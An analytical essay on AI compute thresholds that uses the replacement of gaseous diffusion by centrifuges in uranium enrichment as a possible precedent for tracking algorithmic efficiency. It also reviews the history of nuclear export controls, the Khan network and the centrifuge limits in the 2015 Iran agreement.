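# Uranium enrichment efficiency as a precedent for tracking algorithmic efficiency under AI compute thresholds

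## Uranium enrichment, training compute and the question that links them

Uranium enrichment raises uranium's share of the isotope uranium-235 so that the material can be used in a power reactor or, at far higher levels, a weapon. The big enrichment plants of the early nuclear age used gaseous diffusion, which took enormous amounts of electricity. Gas centrifuges need only a small fraction of that electricity to do the same enrichment, and they have since replaced diffusion everywhere. The change weakened some nuclear controls but not others.

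Several laws place duties on the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model only if training the model took more than a fixed amount of computation, but researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If a better enrichment process upset nuclear controls, should AI regulators measure how fast training methods improve? The answer depends on what nuclear officials were counting and whether a count of computation is the same sort of measure.

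### Enrichment and its units

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235. The two isotopes are chemically identical, so every enrichment process, past or present, relies directly or indirectly on their difference in mass. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, a guide from the industry's trade body, puts that difference at 1.27 percent.

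The word "enrichment" refers to both the process and its result, as in "uranium at 4 percent enrichment." The main threshold used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is 20 percent. Uranium below that level is low enriched, while uranium at or above it is high enriched, which the agency classes as material that could go into a weapon without further enrichment. The agency also runs safeguards, the inspections and material accounting it uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

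In gaseous diffusion, operators pumped a gaseous uranium compound through porous barriers, and the lighter molecules, which contain uranium-235, passed through slightly faster (US Department of Energy, *Uranium Enrichment, Explained*, 2025). A gas centrifuge spins the same gas at high speed, driving the heavier molecules outward.

The separation factor measures how much a single enrichment stage achieves. The European Nuclear Society's *Separation factor* defines it, in effect, as the ratio of uranium-235 to the other isotopes after the stage, divided by the same ratio before it. A factor of 1 means that the ratio did not change.

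The industry measures the enrichment work done by a whole plant, or needed for a year's order of fuel, in separative work units (SWU). The unit combines the quantity of uranium, the enrichment of the product and the amount of uranium-235 left in the depleted uranium, but leaves out the energy used. A year's fuel for a typical large reactor takes about 140,000 SWU, according to the World Nuclear Association. That number is the same for diffusion and centrifuge plants, although a diffusion plant uses about fifty times as much electricity.

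### Training compute and algorithmic efficiency

Developers train today's AI models rather than programming their abilities in directly. During training, software adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, a little at a time while it works through a vast body of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two decimal numbers. FLOPS, with a capital S, means operations per second and measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips (*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, 2025). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) puts the training compute of the language model GPT-2 at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and that of its successor GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much.

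A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies to a model or its developer. Regulators would rather judge a model by what it can do, but, as Belfield points out, they often learn that only after training, or even after release. Compute is simple and cheap to calculate. Heim and Koessler add in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that it is hard to cheat on, because a developer who cuts compute without changing the method gets a weaker model. They make an exception for better methods, which they regard as natural progress rather than evasion. That seems fair to the developer, but a better method affects the regulator's count in the same way as evasion would. Every regime that *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys counts only training compute and leaves out the compute used to run a finished model.

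Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a model gains per unit of training compute. A better method can similarly reduce the work needed to find a name in an alphabetical list of a thousand. Reading from the top may take a thousand comparisons. Opening the list in the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the name and repeating the step takes about ten. Both methods find the same name, so someone who judged them by counting comparisons would underestimate the faster one.

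AI researchers have made savings of that kind many times. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites image recognition, where the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by 97.7 percent between 2012 and 2019. The same progress also makes models more capable for the same amount of compute. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that used the same amount of training compute as the company's older GPT-3 but does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Better data may account for much of this improvement, so the usual label "algorithmic" is slightly misleading.

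*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes algorithmic efficiency, which is performance per FLOP, from the price-performance of hardware, which is FLOP per dollar. Better methods reduce the number of operations needed for a given capability, whereas cheaper chips let more developers afford to cross a compute threshold without changing that number.

Researchers measure an improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to increase to produce the same benefit without the improvement. If reaching a certain test score takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with an old method and 10²⁴ FLOP with a new one, the gain is 3. Multiplying the compute a developer actually used by the gain gives what Epoch AI and others call effective compute, the amount the old method would have needed for the same result.

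All this requires a measure of "the same result". One common choice is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first and usually longest stage of training. Another is a score on a set of test questions. The choice can change the answer a good deal.

Distillation makes the count of operations itself ambiguous. A developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so part of the new model's capability comes from the compute used to train the stronger model. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the capabilities of its teacher, the language model BERT, with about 3 percent of the compute used to train BERT. That 3 percent excludes BERT's own training compute, which could arguably be counted toward DistilBERT's total.

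Although the SWU and the FLOP are the standard units of their fields, a SWU measures the separation a plant has accomplished, while a FLOP measures the effort a developer has spent. The FLOP is therefore closer to the kilowatt-hour. Efficiency in enrichment is SWU per kilowatt-hour, and in AI it is capability per FLOP, though capability has no agreed unit. A limit on the SWU a plant may perform would have meant the same thing before and after the centrifuge, but a fixed limit on its electricity use would have become far looser. A fixed compute threshold likewise becomes looser when algorithms become more efficient.

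### Who compared compute with uranium, and why

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are common, and most concern something broader than computation. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Their subjects include the scientists who foresaw the bomb, arms races, international agencies and the licensing of power stations. Some also discuss control of physical inputs, comparing advanced chips to fissile material.

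The fullest version of this comparison is in an appendix to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a paper by nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, several universities and other institutes. Miners and millers turn ore into yellowcake concentrate, which enrichment plants turn into low-enriched or highly enriched uranium. Similarly, chipmakers turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train models that fall below or above some level of capability. Each step in both chains is slow, difficult and expensive, and an outsider could in principle monitor it.

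Sastry and colleagues wanted the comparison to provide a model for record-keeping. They suggest that governments might track chips from the factory to the data centre, much as governments and the IAEA use inspections, export controls and serial numbers to record who produces nuclear material, where it goes and what becomes of it. They think chips may even be easier to track in one respect, because some steps in making them depend on a single company, while the sensitive goods on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the main association of nuclear exporters, have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. They call the analogy imperfect but encouraging.

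In a footnote to the appendix, the group concedes that chips are really where the process happens, not the material that goes through it, so a single chip is more like a centrifuge and a data centre more like an enrichment plant. On that reading, the step from diffusion to centrifuges would correspond to better chips, which do not change how many FLOP a capability needs. The centrifuge can be a precedent for better *algorithms* only if the enrichment process stands for the training method and electricity stands for compute. That mapping is defensible, but the appendix does not use it. The appendix treats enrichment as a single step and does not discuss replacing one process with another.

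Other writers mostly compare compute or chips to uranium to argue for controls on them. Belfield, one of the nineteen, used the nuclear model to argue for a non-proliferation agreement on advanced chips. Hendrycks and colleagues, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), want governments to treat such chips as they treat enriched uranium. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues for capping computation, and likens large amounts of it to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Klyman and Piliero, in *AI and the A-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), accept that the inputs are similar, since few states could ever enrich uranium on an industrial scale and few actors now have the chips to build advanced models. But they consider the differences between the technologies more significant than the similarities. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework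 for AI Governance* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, reaches the same conclusion, partly because of gains in efficiency.

The concern about algorithmic efficiency has its own literature and does not depend on the comparison with uranium. Sastry and colleagues warn in the body of their paper that a threshold such as 10²⁶ operations can go out of date fairly quickly, and they advise regulators to review such thresholds at least once a year. Belfield says that significant algorithmic improvements would make his proposals much less compelling. More recently, Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers a ban on training above a set amount of compute and concludes that governments would have to lower the limit once developers could train dangerous models beneath it.

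### The argument from precedent

Put the history of enrichment together with the worry about thresholds and the result is an argument with three premises:

1. Gains in the efficiency of enrichment weakened nuclear controls.
2. Compute thresholds resemble the controls that those gains weakened.
3. Tracking the efficiency of enrichment would have helped the people in charge of nuclear controls, and tracking algorithmic efficiency would help AI regulators.

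If all three hold, regulators who rely on compute thresholds have a historical reason to measure how fast training methods improve.

The claim about nuclear history is partly causal. Centrifuges use less electricity than diffusion plants, but they also differ in other ways, such as being economic at a smaller scale. If one of those other differences caused most of the harm to nonproliferation, a regulator tracking kilowatt-hours per SWU would have been using the wrong measure, or at best one that happened to change at the same time.

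Whether a compute threshold resembles nuclear controls is harder to settle, because those controls work in different ways. A safeguards inspector who weighs uranium and measures its enrichment gets the same answer whichever process produced it, while an analyst who looks for signs of a large plant gets answers that depend on the process. If a compute threshold were more like the inspector's measurements, the precedent would count against the argument. The pairing of FLOP with electricity suggests that it is more like the analyst's signs. But a threshold is also a line in a statute, which legislators or officials can move, and the enrichment side of the comparison has nothing quite like that.

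A measurement is useful only to someone who can act on it. An AI regulator with a good estimate of algorithmic progress could lower a threshold or add a second test. It is less clear what a nuclear official could have done on learning that a SWU now took much less electricity, and the historical half of the third premise depends on the answer.

The conclusion could be right even if the argument fails. Sastry and colleagues based their advice about yearly reviews on the pace of the technology alone, and a regulator might do the same. The enrichment precedent is useful only if it adds something, such as evidence about which controls fail first or how officials cope when they do. Hatz observes that scholars often learn from nuclear comparisons where the two cases differ, because it also helps to know which policies would not carry over. That is a reasonable defence of studying the history, but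 a weaker defence of using it to justify a particular policy, since the two cases must then be alike in the respects that matter to that policy.

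## How centrifuges made gaseous diffusion plants obsolete

A single pass through a diffusion barrier barely separates the isotopes, with a separation factor of at most about 1.004 (Abajian and Fishman, *Supplying enriched uranium*, Physics Today, 1973). Centrifuges do much better, though their separation factor varies with the machine. Abajian and Fishman give 1.1 to 1.2 for machines of around 1960, other sources start the range at 1.05, and *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) gives 1.2 to 1.5.

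The separation factor alone does not explain why the diffusion plants closed. It describes one stage, and an operator can make up for a weak stage by repeating it many times, so a plant's efficiency depends on the cost of running all the stages. South Africa's Helikon plant of the early 1980s used a different process with a separation factor of about 1.03, well above diffusion's. By the World Nuclear Association's figures, it still used some 10,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per SWU, about four times as much as diffusion.

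### Electricity per SWU

Estimates of the electricity used in gaseous diffusion agree fairly well. The World Nuclear Association gives about 2,500 kWh per SWU, and *Measures of the Environmental Footprint of the Front End of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Schneider, Carlsen and Tavrides, 2010) reports estimates between 2,420 and 3,050. Most of the electricity went into compressing the gas before each pass and removing the resulting heat. Consumption changed little over the life of the technology, which Schneider et al. attribute to the low limit on how much enrichment one pass can achieve.

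Centrifuges don't have the efficiency ceiling that gaseous diffusion has, and engineers kept improving them. Schneider and colleagues used estimates of centrifuges' energy use that differed by a factor of up to five, and they attributed the disagreement to the estimates' dates. The curve they fitted to the estimates falls by a little under 6 percent a year and reaches about 40 kWh per SWU in 2010.

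This explains why some accounts say that centrifuges use a tenth of diffusion's electricity and others say a fiftieth. A tenth was about right for the machines of the 1970s but is now out of date. On the fitted curve, centrifuges reached a tenth of diffusion's 2,500 kWh in about 1979. A few years earlier, Abajian and Fishman had put them at 10 to 15 percent of diffusion's consumption.

Later figures come mostly from Urenco, the British, German and Dutch enrichment company. The table takes them from the World Nuclear Association's *Energy Return on Investment* and Urenco's *GRI Content Index 2025* (2026), and compares each with 2,500 kWh for diffusion.

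| Year | Centrifuge, kWh per SWU | Diffusion uses this many times as much | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 300–400 (estimate) | 6–8 | Abajian and Fishman |
| 2001–02 | 62 (one Urenco site) | 40 | World Nuclear Association |
| 2006 | 50 (Urenco) | 50 | World Nuclear Association |
| 2010 | 40 (fitted curve) | 63 | Schneider and colleagues |
| 2025 | 33 (Urenco, all energy) | 76 | Urenco |

The curve extrapolates better backwards than forwards. For 1973 it gives about 340 kWh, in the middle of Abajian and Fishman's range, which was not used to fit it. For 2025 it gives about 17 kWh, roughly half of what Urenco reports. Urenco's figure includes fuel as well as electricity, but electricity alone still comes to about 31 kWh. Progress seems to have slowed, at least at Urenco, and an official who had relied on the old trend would have underestimated its energy use by a factor of nearly two.

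The popular claim that centrifuges use fifty times less electricity than gaseous diffusion also needs some care. Fifty is a fair round number for the generation of centrifuges that replaced France's diffusion plant, but it is not a measurement. It appears in *EURODIF's uranium enrichment plant ceases production permanently* (2012), the closure announcement from the plant's operator, AREVA. AREVA's successor, Orano, supports it by comparing the power drawn by the old plant and its replacement, 2,500 megawatts against 50. But the old plant also had a larger capacity, 10.8 million SWU a year against 7.5 million, so Orano's numbers imply a ratio of about 35 per SWU. *French enrichment plant to close in 2012*, from World Nuclear News, describes an agreement that released 3,000 megawatts in two steps for other customers, so the old plant may have drawn more than 2,500 megawatts at full output.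 If it drew 3,000, the ratio would be about 42.

### One reactor and the old American plants

The difference is easier to picture for a single power reactor of 1,000 megawatts, whose yearly fuel takes about 140,000 SWU:

- By diffusion, 140,000 SWU × 2,500 kWh = 350 million kWh.
- By centrifuge, 140,000 SWU × 50 kWh = 7 million kWh.

The reactor generates 24 million kWh a day at full power. It would take about two weeks to generate the electricity that diffusion used to enrich its fuel, but only about seven hours to generate what centrifuges use. At Urenco's 2025 figure, it would take less than five hours. The World Nuclear Association calculates 5.8 million kWh for centrifuges, assuming less enrichment work per year.

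Diffusion therefore never used more than a modest share of the electricity generated from its product, around 5 percent in this example. The plants used so much electricity because each supplied many reactors and, earlier, a weapons programme. In 1973 the United States had three plants, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Portsmouth in Ohio and Paducah in Kentucky, with a combined capacity of 17.2 million SWU a year. At full capacity they drew about 6,000 megawatts, which Abajian and Fishman estimated was enough for Philadelphia, San Francisco and Denver combined. That works out to roughly 3,050 kWh per SWU, the top of the published range.

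The energy figures that Urenco published for 2025 imply that it did almost exactly 17.2 million SWU of enrichment work that year, as much as the American plants could do in 1973. It used an average of about 61 megawatts of electricity, about a hundredth of the power those plants needed.

### From the wartime choice to the last closure

American scientists tried centrifuges during the Second World War but could not make them reliable, and the government chose the simpler diffusion process. Centrifuge work continued after the war, especially in the Soviet Union, where Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war, helped solve the reliability problem. According to Wood and colleagues, American intelligence agents intercepted Zippe on his release in 1956, and he later agreed to repeat the work at the University of Virginia. His report came out in 1960. Schneider and colleagues date the first Soviet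 centrifuge production to the same year, but Russia did not phase out diffusion until 1992.

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to pool their centrifuge research, and Urenco grew out of that partnership. By the summer of 1973, workers at Capenhurst in England were replacing old diffusion equipment with centrifuges.

France instead built a new diffusion plant at Tricastin with several foreign partners and opened it in 1979. The plant, later named Georges Besse, came to supply about a quarter of world demand. AREVA has said that diffusion was the most efficient enrichment technology when the plant was built. The 1973 estimates of electricity use per SWU contradict that, but the claim is more reasonable if "efficient" means something like "proven at that scale", since nobody in the West had yet run a centrifuge plant anywhere near as large.

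Georges Besse II, the centrifuge plant that replaced the old diffusion plant, opened officially in December 2010 and started commercial production in April 2011. When the diffusion plant stopped on 7 June 2012, the new plant had only about 1.5 million SWU of yearly capacity installed. It reached its full capacity of 7.5 million SWU a year at the end of 2016.

Paducah outlasted it by a year, ceasing enrichment at about the end of May 2013. The plant had operated since September 1952, according to World Nuclear News' *Paducah enrichment plant to be closed* (2013), although Abajian and Fishman date its start to 1954. Paducah was the last commercial diffusion plant. World Nuclear News called it the last in the world, but Argentina restarted a small plant in 2010 and halted it again in 2018 without using it commercially, according to the World Nuclear Association. Forty years passed between the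 conversion at Capenhurst and the closure of Paducah, which is a very long time by the standards of AI methods.

### Why the old plants kept running

In 1973 the centrifuge looked better than gaseous diffusion on paper, but no one in the West had operated a large centrifuge plant, so buyers there had no record of how often the machines would fail or what it would cost to maintain and replace them. Abajian and Fishman thought this lack of experience was the centrifuge's only disadvantage, but they were not neutral, since both worked for a company with a government contract to develop centrifuge components. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the diffusion plants, was more cautious. One of its directors told Congress that centrifuges could compete for some of the new plants the country would need in the 1980s.

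Even favourable estimates showed centrifuges cutting total costs much less than electricity use. Abajian and Fishman reproduce an industry study that put the cost of power at $16.40 to $21.60 per SWU for diffusion and $2.40 to $3.60 for centrifuges. But centrifuges had higher capital and maintenance costs, so the totals were closer, at $39.90 to $43.10 per SWU for diffusion and $30.40 to $39.60 for centrifuges.

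Those totals apply to new plants. The owner of an existing diffusion plant had already spent the capital, so the choice depended on how that plant's running costs compared with the full cost of a new one. At the study's assumed electricity price of 0.8 to 0.9 cents per kWh, and the 3,050 kWh per SWU that the American plants used, power and maintenance come to roughly $26 to $29 per SWU. That is slightly less than the lowest estimate for a new centrifuge plant. It could therefore make sense to keep running a diffusion plant that nobody would now choose to build, as long as electricity stayed cheap. Abajian and Fishman cite a federal projection that electricity prices might triple by 1990, which would have reversed the result.

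Upgrading the existing diffusion plants was also attractive. The Commission planned to spend $850 million on better barriers and greater gas flow, which would raise the three plants' capacity by about 60 percent. That comes to around $80 for each additional SWU of yearly capacity, compared with $120 to $150 for new centrifuges, although the second stage needed another 1,330 megawatts of power.

These plants were built to meet military demand. According to Centrus Energy (formerly USEC, Paducah's last operator), the government opened Paducah in 1952 as part of its programme to make highly enriched uranium for weapons and military reactors. For that purpose, supply presumably mattered more than the price of a SWU. The World Nuclear Association cites an estimate that enrichment used 7 percent of American electricity at the height of the Cold War. In the 1960s, the existing Paducah plant turned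 to civil fuel.

The United States then had trouble replacing its diffusion plants. In 1985 the government backed a laser process, which it abandoned after spending about $2 billion. USEC turned to centrifuges instead, but work on its new plant largely stopped in 2009 for lack of funding. When Paducah closed, the American centrifuge was still at the pilot stage.

Besides using less electricity, a centrifuge plant could start small and grow with demand, as Georges Besse II did. A diffusion plant had to be very large to be economic, and Abajian and Fishman put the investment at more than a billion dollars per plant. The option of starting small made centrifuge plants easier to finance, and it also matters for the spread of nuclear weapons.

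### What "obsolete" meant

Paducah became obsolete because of the amount and cost of the electricity it used, not because it wore out. In its annual report for 2009, USEC described the plant as running at some of its highest efficiency levels ever, yet electricity made up more than 70 percent of production costs. USEC expected centrifuges to cut its electricity use by 95 percent, and USEC's three major competitors already had them.

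USEC had been in difficulty for years. According to a paper from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, written after the laser project failed, the market price of enrichment was about $80 per SWU, less than USEC spent to produce it. USEC still made money, but from older contracts at higher prices and from selling uranium that the government had transferred to it. At $80 per SWU, electricity at 3.2 cents per kWh takes up the entire revenue of a plant that uses 2,500 kWh per SWU. For a centrifuge plant that uses 50 kWh per SWU, the equivalent electricity price is $1.60 per kWh.

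In its final year Paducah depended on an arrangement with the Department of Energy and three power suppliers, which USEC said would expire on 31 May 2013. USEC looked for ways to keep the plant running after that, but the department, which owned it, saw too little benefit for taxpayers. Paducah could still perform 8 million SWU a year, while American reactors needed 12.7 million, according to World Nuclear News. USEC planned to fill its remaining orders from its existing stock and purchases from Russia.

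## How centrifuges weakened some nuclear controls and left others standing

American officials worried about centrifuges more than a decade before they replaced any diffusion plant in the West. In 1959 C. L. Marshall, director of classification at the US Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to keep the design secret so that no "unfriendly nation" would gain a way to separate isotopes with little energy, according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive. Marshall had China in mind and expected it to lack diffusion technology for many years. But the National Security Archive (2012), a research institute at George Washington University that publishes declassified documents, notes that China had already begun building a diffusion plant, which it completed in 1963. Diffusion's enormous power demand made a plant expensive and conspicuous but did not stop a large and determined state from building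 one.

### The warning of 1960

Union Carbide, the contractor that ran the Oak Ridge laboratory for the Commission, reported in February 1960 that a country could build a small secret centrifuge plant, able to supply a few weapons, without too much difficulty. The plant would need about four megawatts of power, compared with hundreds or perhaps thousands for a diffusion plant. It would take up little space and be hard to notice.

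That comparison makes the centrifuge look more efficient than it was. In 1973 diffusion used six to eight times as much electricity per SWU as centrifuges, and the centrifuges of 1960 were presumably less efficient. At the 1973 ratio, a diffusion plant doing the same work as the four-megawatt centrifuge plant would have drawn 24 to 32 megawatts, far less than hundreds. Much of the gap, probably most, came from scale, since only the centrifuge made sense in a small plant. An official who tracked only kilowatt-hours per SWU would probably have missed most of the change.

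The Commission's staff also compared the centrifuge with the other route to a bomb, making plutonium in a reactor, and judged the centrifuge only "slightly more attractive". Reactors had a proven record, but they were hard to hide and needed more uranium, more labour and more specialised equipment. So even a perfect ban on centrifuges would have left countries seeking a bomb with an alternative that was nearly as good.

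In April 1960 the staff proposed classifying the newest centrifuge research at home and abroad, putting safeguards on exported machines, and controlling the uranium trade. Secrecy could cover only the latest advances, because earlier work was already public. The staff also wanted talks with West Germany and the Netherlands, whose programmes were unclassified. They regarded the West German programme as the most complete in the world, so American secrecy would have achieved little unless West Germany also classified its work.

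Few of the people involved expected this to work well. The State Department's adviser on atomic energy, Philip Farley, thought the West Germans might refuse, since secret research could lead their neighbours to suspect a weapons programme. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) quotes the Commission's chairman, John McCone, as doubting that anyone could control the technology when a country like Switzerland could develop it independently, though he still thought the attempt "worth trying". British experts objected that enough research was already public for a country to build inefficient centrifuges, which could still make highly enriched uranium.

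The four governments nevertheless reached a "gentlemen's agreement" on secrecy during 1960 and 1961. Details leaked, and a front-page New York Times story helped publicize the centrifuge's potential worldwide. Secrecy was strict inside the United States. According to a Commission report cited by Burr, only 495 Americans had held clearances for centrifuge information by late 1966, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion and more than 500,000 for nuclear weapons.

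The Commission also paid to find out how good centrifuges could get. Some staff wanted an expanded $2 million-a-year programme, partly so that the United States would know what other countries could produce. The Commission apparently settled for a smaller Union Carbide project, meant to establish the technology's economic and proliferation consequences rather than to lead to a plant. The project is a precedent for government tracking of enrichment technology for the sake of nuclear controls.

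In 1964, Union Carbide revised its estimates of how many years a country would need to build a working plant. The table gives these estimates.

| Type of country | 1960 | 1964, without knowledge of American work | 1964, with that knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced industrial, such as West Germany | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Intermediate, such as Brazil | 6.5 | 9 | 7 |
| Little industry, such as Egypt | 8, with foreign help | Not possible | 9, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

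Closer study lengthened the estimates for countries working alone, even though American engineers had improved the centrifuge in the meantime. It also gave officials a reason to guard American work, since knowledge of it would save an advanced country three years and an intermediate one two. The Commission tightened controls on access to its data, including for private companies. It also tried to formalize the informal understandings with the Netherlands and West Germany, but the West Germans strongly opposed this.

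### Khan and his customers

India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and Pakistan stepped up its own weapons programme in response. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for Urenco in the Netherlands, copied centrifuge blueprints and later took what he had learned back to Pakistan. He still needed equipment, and Burr describes how he and his associates used secret procurement networks to buy items that had ordinary industrial uses. They used these to build an enrichment plant at Kahuta, which produced the uranium for Pakistan's first bomb.

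The 1964 study had listed Pakistan among the countries with little technological or industrial skill, which could succeed only with foreign advisers, knowledge of American work and imported equipment. Khan, a metallurgist who had worked in the Netherlands, brought expertise and designs from Europe and imported much of the equipment. The forecast was rather good on that point, although nobody could have used it to identify Khan.

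Khan then became a supplier. Wood and colleagues recount that Iraq, which had started its own centrifuge programme in 1987, turned down Khan's offer because it feared a sting operation. Iran and Libya bought from him. Britain and the United States later persuaded Libya to give up its programme, and most of the equipment went to the United States. Iran's programme had been running for more than 15 years when outside groups exposed it in August 2002. The National Security Archive also names North Korea as a recipient of Khan's technology and India as a possible one.

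### Controls on the process and controls on the material

Some nuclear controls depend on the enrichment process (the equipment and resources it requires), and others depend on the material (the uranium itself). Centrifuges affected the two kinds of control differently, so it matters which kind a compute threshold resembles.

| Control | Depends on | After the centrifuge |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a plant by its size or power supply | Process | Much weaker |
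| High cost as a barrier | Process | Much weaker |
| Lists of equipment whose export needs approval | Process | Needed rewriting |
| Limits on the number of machines | Process | Looser whenever machines improve |
| Enrichment percentage | Material | Same meaning |
| The IAEA's "significant quantity" | Material | Same meaning |

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of a nuclear material from which the IAEA cannot rule out someone making a bomb. The amount depends on the material, not on how it was produced. Neither this measure nor the 20 percent threshold for highly enriched uranium had to change when centrifuges replaced diffusion.

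Cost was one barrier that depended on the enrichment process. Few countries could afford to copy the American diffusion plants, but centrifuges made even an inefficient national plant affordable for a country with nuclear power. Wood and colleagues calculate that a country that paid three times the market price to enrich its own uranium would raise the cost of its nuclear electricity by less than 10 percent. Governments that wanted to discourage national enrichment could still argue that buying fuel abroad was cheaper, but the saving was too small to persuade a country that worried about being cut off.

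Material-based controls still measured the right thing with centrifuges, but they became less useful. Safeguards are supposed to reveal a violation early enough for other governments to respond, since they do not physically prevent a country from making a weapon. According to Wood and colleagues, centrifuges made timely detection harder in two ways. A secret centrifuge plant is harder to find, so inspectors may never get to measure its uranium. A declared plant can also switch from reactor fuel to weapons material so fast that a correct measurement may come too late.

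Low electricity use helps make a plant hard to find, but it has little to do with the speed of the switch, which Wood and colleagues attribute to the centrifuge's higher separation factor and the small amount of gas inside the machines. A record of electricity per SWU would therefore have been relevant to only one of the two ways in which centrifuges undermined safeguards. Wood and colleagues add that the weakness in safeguards went largely unnoticed while only nuclear-armed states and their close allies had centrifuges.

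### Rewriting the export lists

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires its members to insist on safeguards when they export equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making nuclear material. The treaty does not define that equipment. A group of exporters called the Zangger Committee defined it in 1974 with a "trigger list" of items whose export triggers the safeguards requirement. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which first met in 1975, adopted a slightly longer version.

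The list then needed more detail. Strulak (1993), a Polish diplomat who chaired the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 meeting, describes what happened next in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*. The Zangger Committee refined its list several times to cover centrifuge equipment and published a consolidated version in 1990. The revisions also covered diffusion equipment, because the first list had been too vague, so the shift to centrifuges was only one reason for them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not meet for more than thirteen years after 1977 and left its own list unchanged, and Khan built up his network during the same period.

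Strulak attributes most of the delay to commercial interest, saying that some suppliers did not want stricter conditions on their exports. His example is a separate dispute over whether a buyer had to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities, so it is only indirect evidence about the equipment list. But he also says the need to update the list was evident at the time. If so, better information about centrifuges would not have helped much, since the members already knew enough to act and did not meet.

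The 1991 Gulf War ended the delay by drawing attention to how much Iraq had bought abroad. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?* explains, without naming the country, that a secret weapons programme had acquired unlisted goods with both civil and nuclear uses and used them to make items on the trigger list. In 1992 the group's 27 members agreed to control about 65 such dual-use items. They also updated the trigger list, which dated from 1978, as the British minister Douglas Hogg told Parliament that July (Hansard 1992). The dual-use controls took effect at the start of 1993, about 33 years after the Commission's staff had proposed controls on centrifuge exports.

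By then a working group had also agreed on entries for several other enrichment methods, including lasers, which no commercial plant used. This was sensible because exporters could now control a method's equipment before the method spread. The Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened its rules on transfers of enrichment technology in 2011 and completed a review with 54 amendments to its lists in 2013. The United States added further changes to its own export rules in August 2023, according to Mondaq's *BIS Promulgates CCL Changes Based On Nuclear Supplier Group Commitments*.

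### The Iran agreement of 2015

Inspections also had to adapt. The most detailed example is the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which Iran reached in 2015 with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States. Its *Annex I* contains the nuclear terms.

Inspectors could use instruments that measured enrichment continuously and electronic seals that transmitted their status. They could visit Natanz, the main enrichment site, daily on request. For 20 years they were to keep an inventory of key centrifuge components and monitor the equipment that made them, and for 25 years they were to track all of Iran's uranium concentrate to the plants that converted it. These longer-lasting measures suited centrifuge plants, which are hard to spot from outside but still need machines and uranium. The Commission's staff had suggested something similar in 1960 when they asked for controls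 on the uranium trade.

The agreement also limited the material directly. For 15 years, Iran was to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, measured as uranium hexafluoride. These limits did not depend on which machines Iran used.

More productive centrifuges weaken a limit on the number of machines, because a plant's capacity is the number of machines multiplied by the SWU each performs in a year. For 10 years, Iran was to enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges. If it could have replaced them with a type four times as productive, it could have done the work of 20,240 old ones without violating the cap.

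The negotiators closed that gap by restricting improvement as well as numbers:

- All 5,060 machines had to be of a single type, the IR-1, Iran's oldest.
- Iran could test only named types of newer machine, in small numbers and without accumulating enriched uranium.
- Iran could study new designs on computers, but could not build a prototype without approval from a commission of the parties.
- Every other enrichment process was off limits, including lasers and gaseous diffusion.

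This is the closest nuclear history comes to a precedent for tracking efficiency under a fixed limit. Before the agreement took effect, the parties had to settle on a standard way to describe each type of centrifuge and a procedure for measuring the performance of three types. The IAEA was then to confirm every year that Iran's research matched a plan Iran had submitted. The parties evidently thought that counting centrifuges was of little use unless they also knew what each one could do.

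But the negotiators were concerned with output per machine. Annex I does not limit electricity per SWU, the measure by which centrifuges beat diffusion. And the performance data mainly supported a freeze. The agreement kept better machines out of production so that the cap of 5,060 machines would not need to change, and it had no formula for lowering the cap as machines improved. A cap in SWU would have accounted for better machines more directly, though inspectors can presumably count machines more easily than they can verify their output.

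The freeze was also temporary. The limits on the number and type of machines were to last 10 years, compared with 15 for the limits on enrichment and stocks, and Iran could start making parts for two newer types after eight years. Even if everyone had kept to the agreement, the restrictions on machines would have started to expire in January 2026.

The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran later exceeded its limits. The agreement is now defunct in practice. UN sanctions returned in September 2025, although Russia and China deny that they are in force (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). Iran has kept inspectors out of its bombed nuclear sites since June 2025 (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

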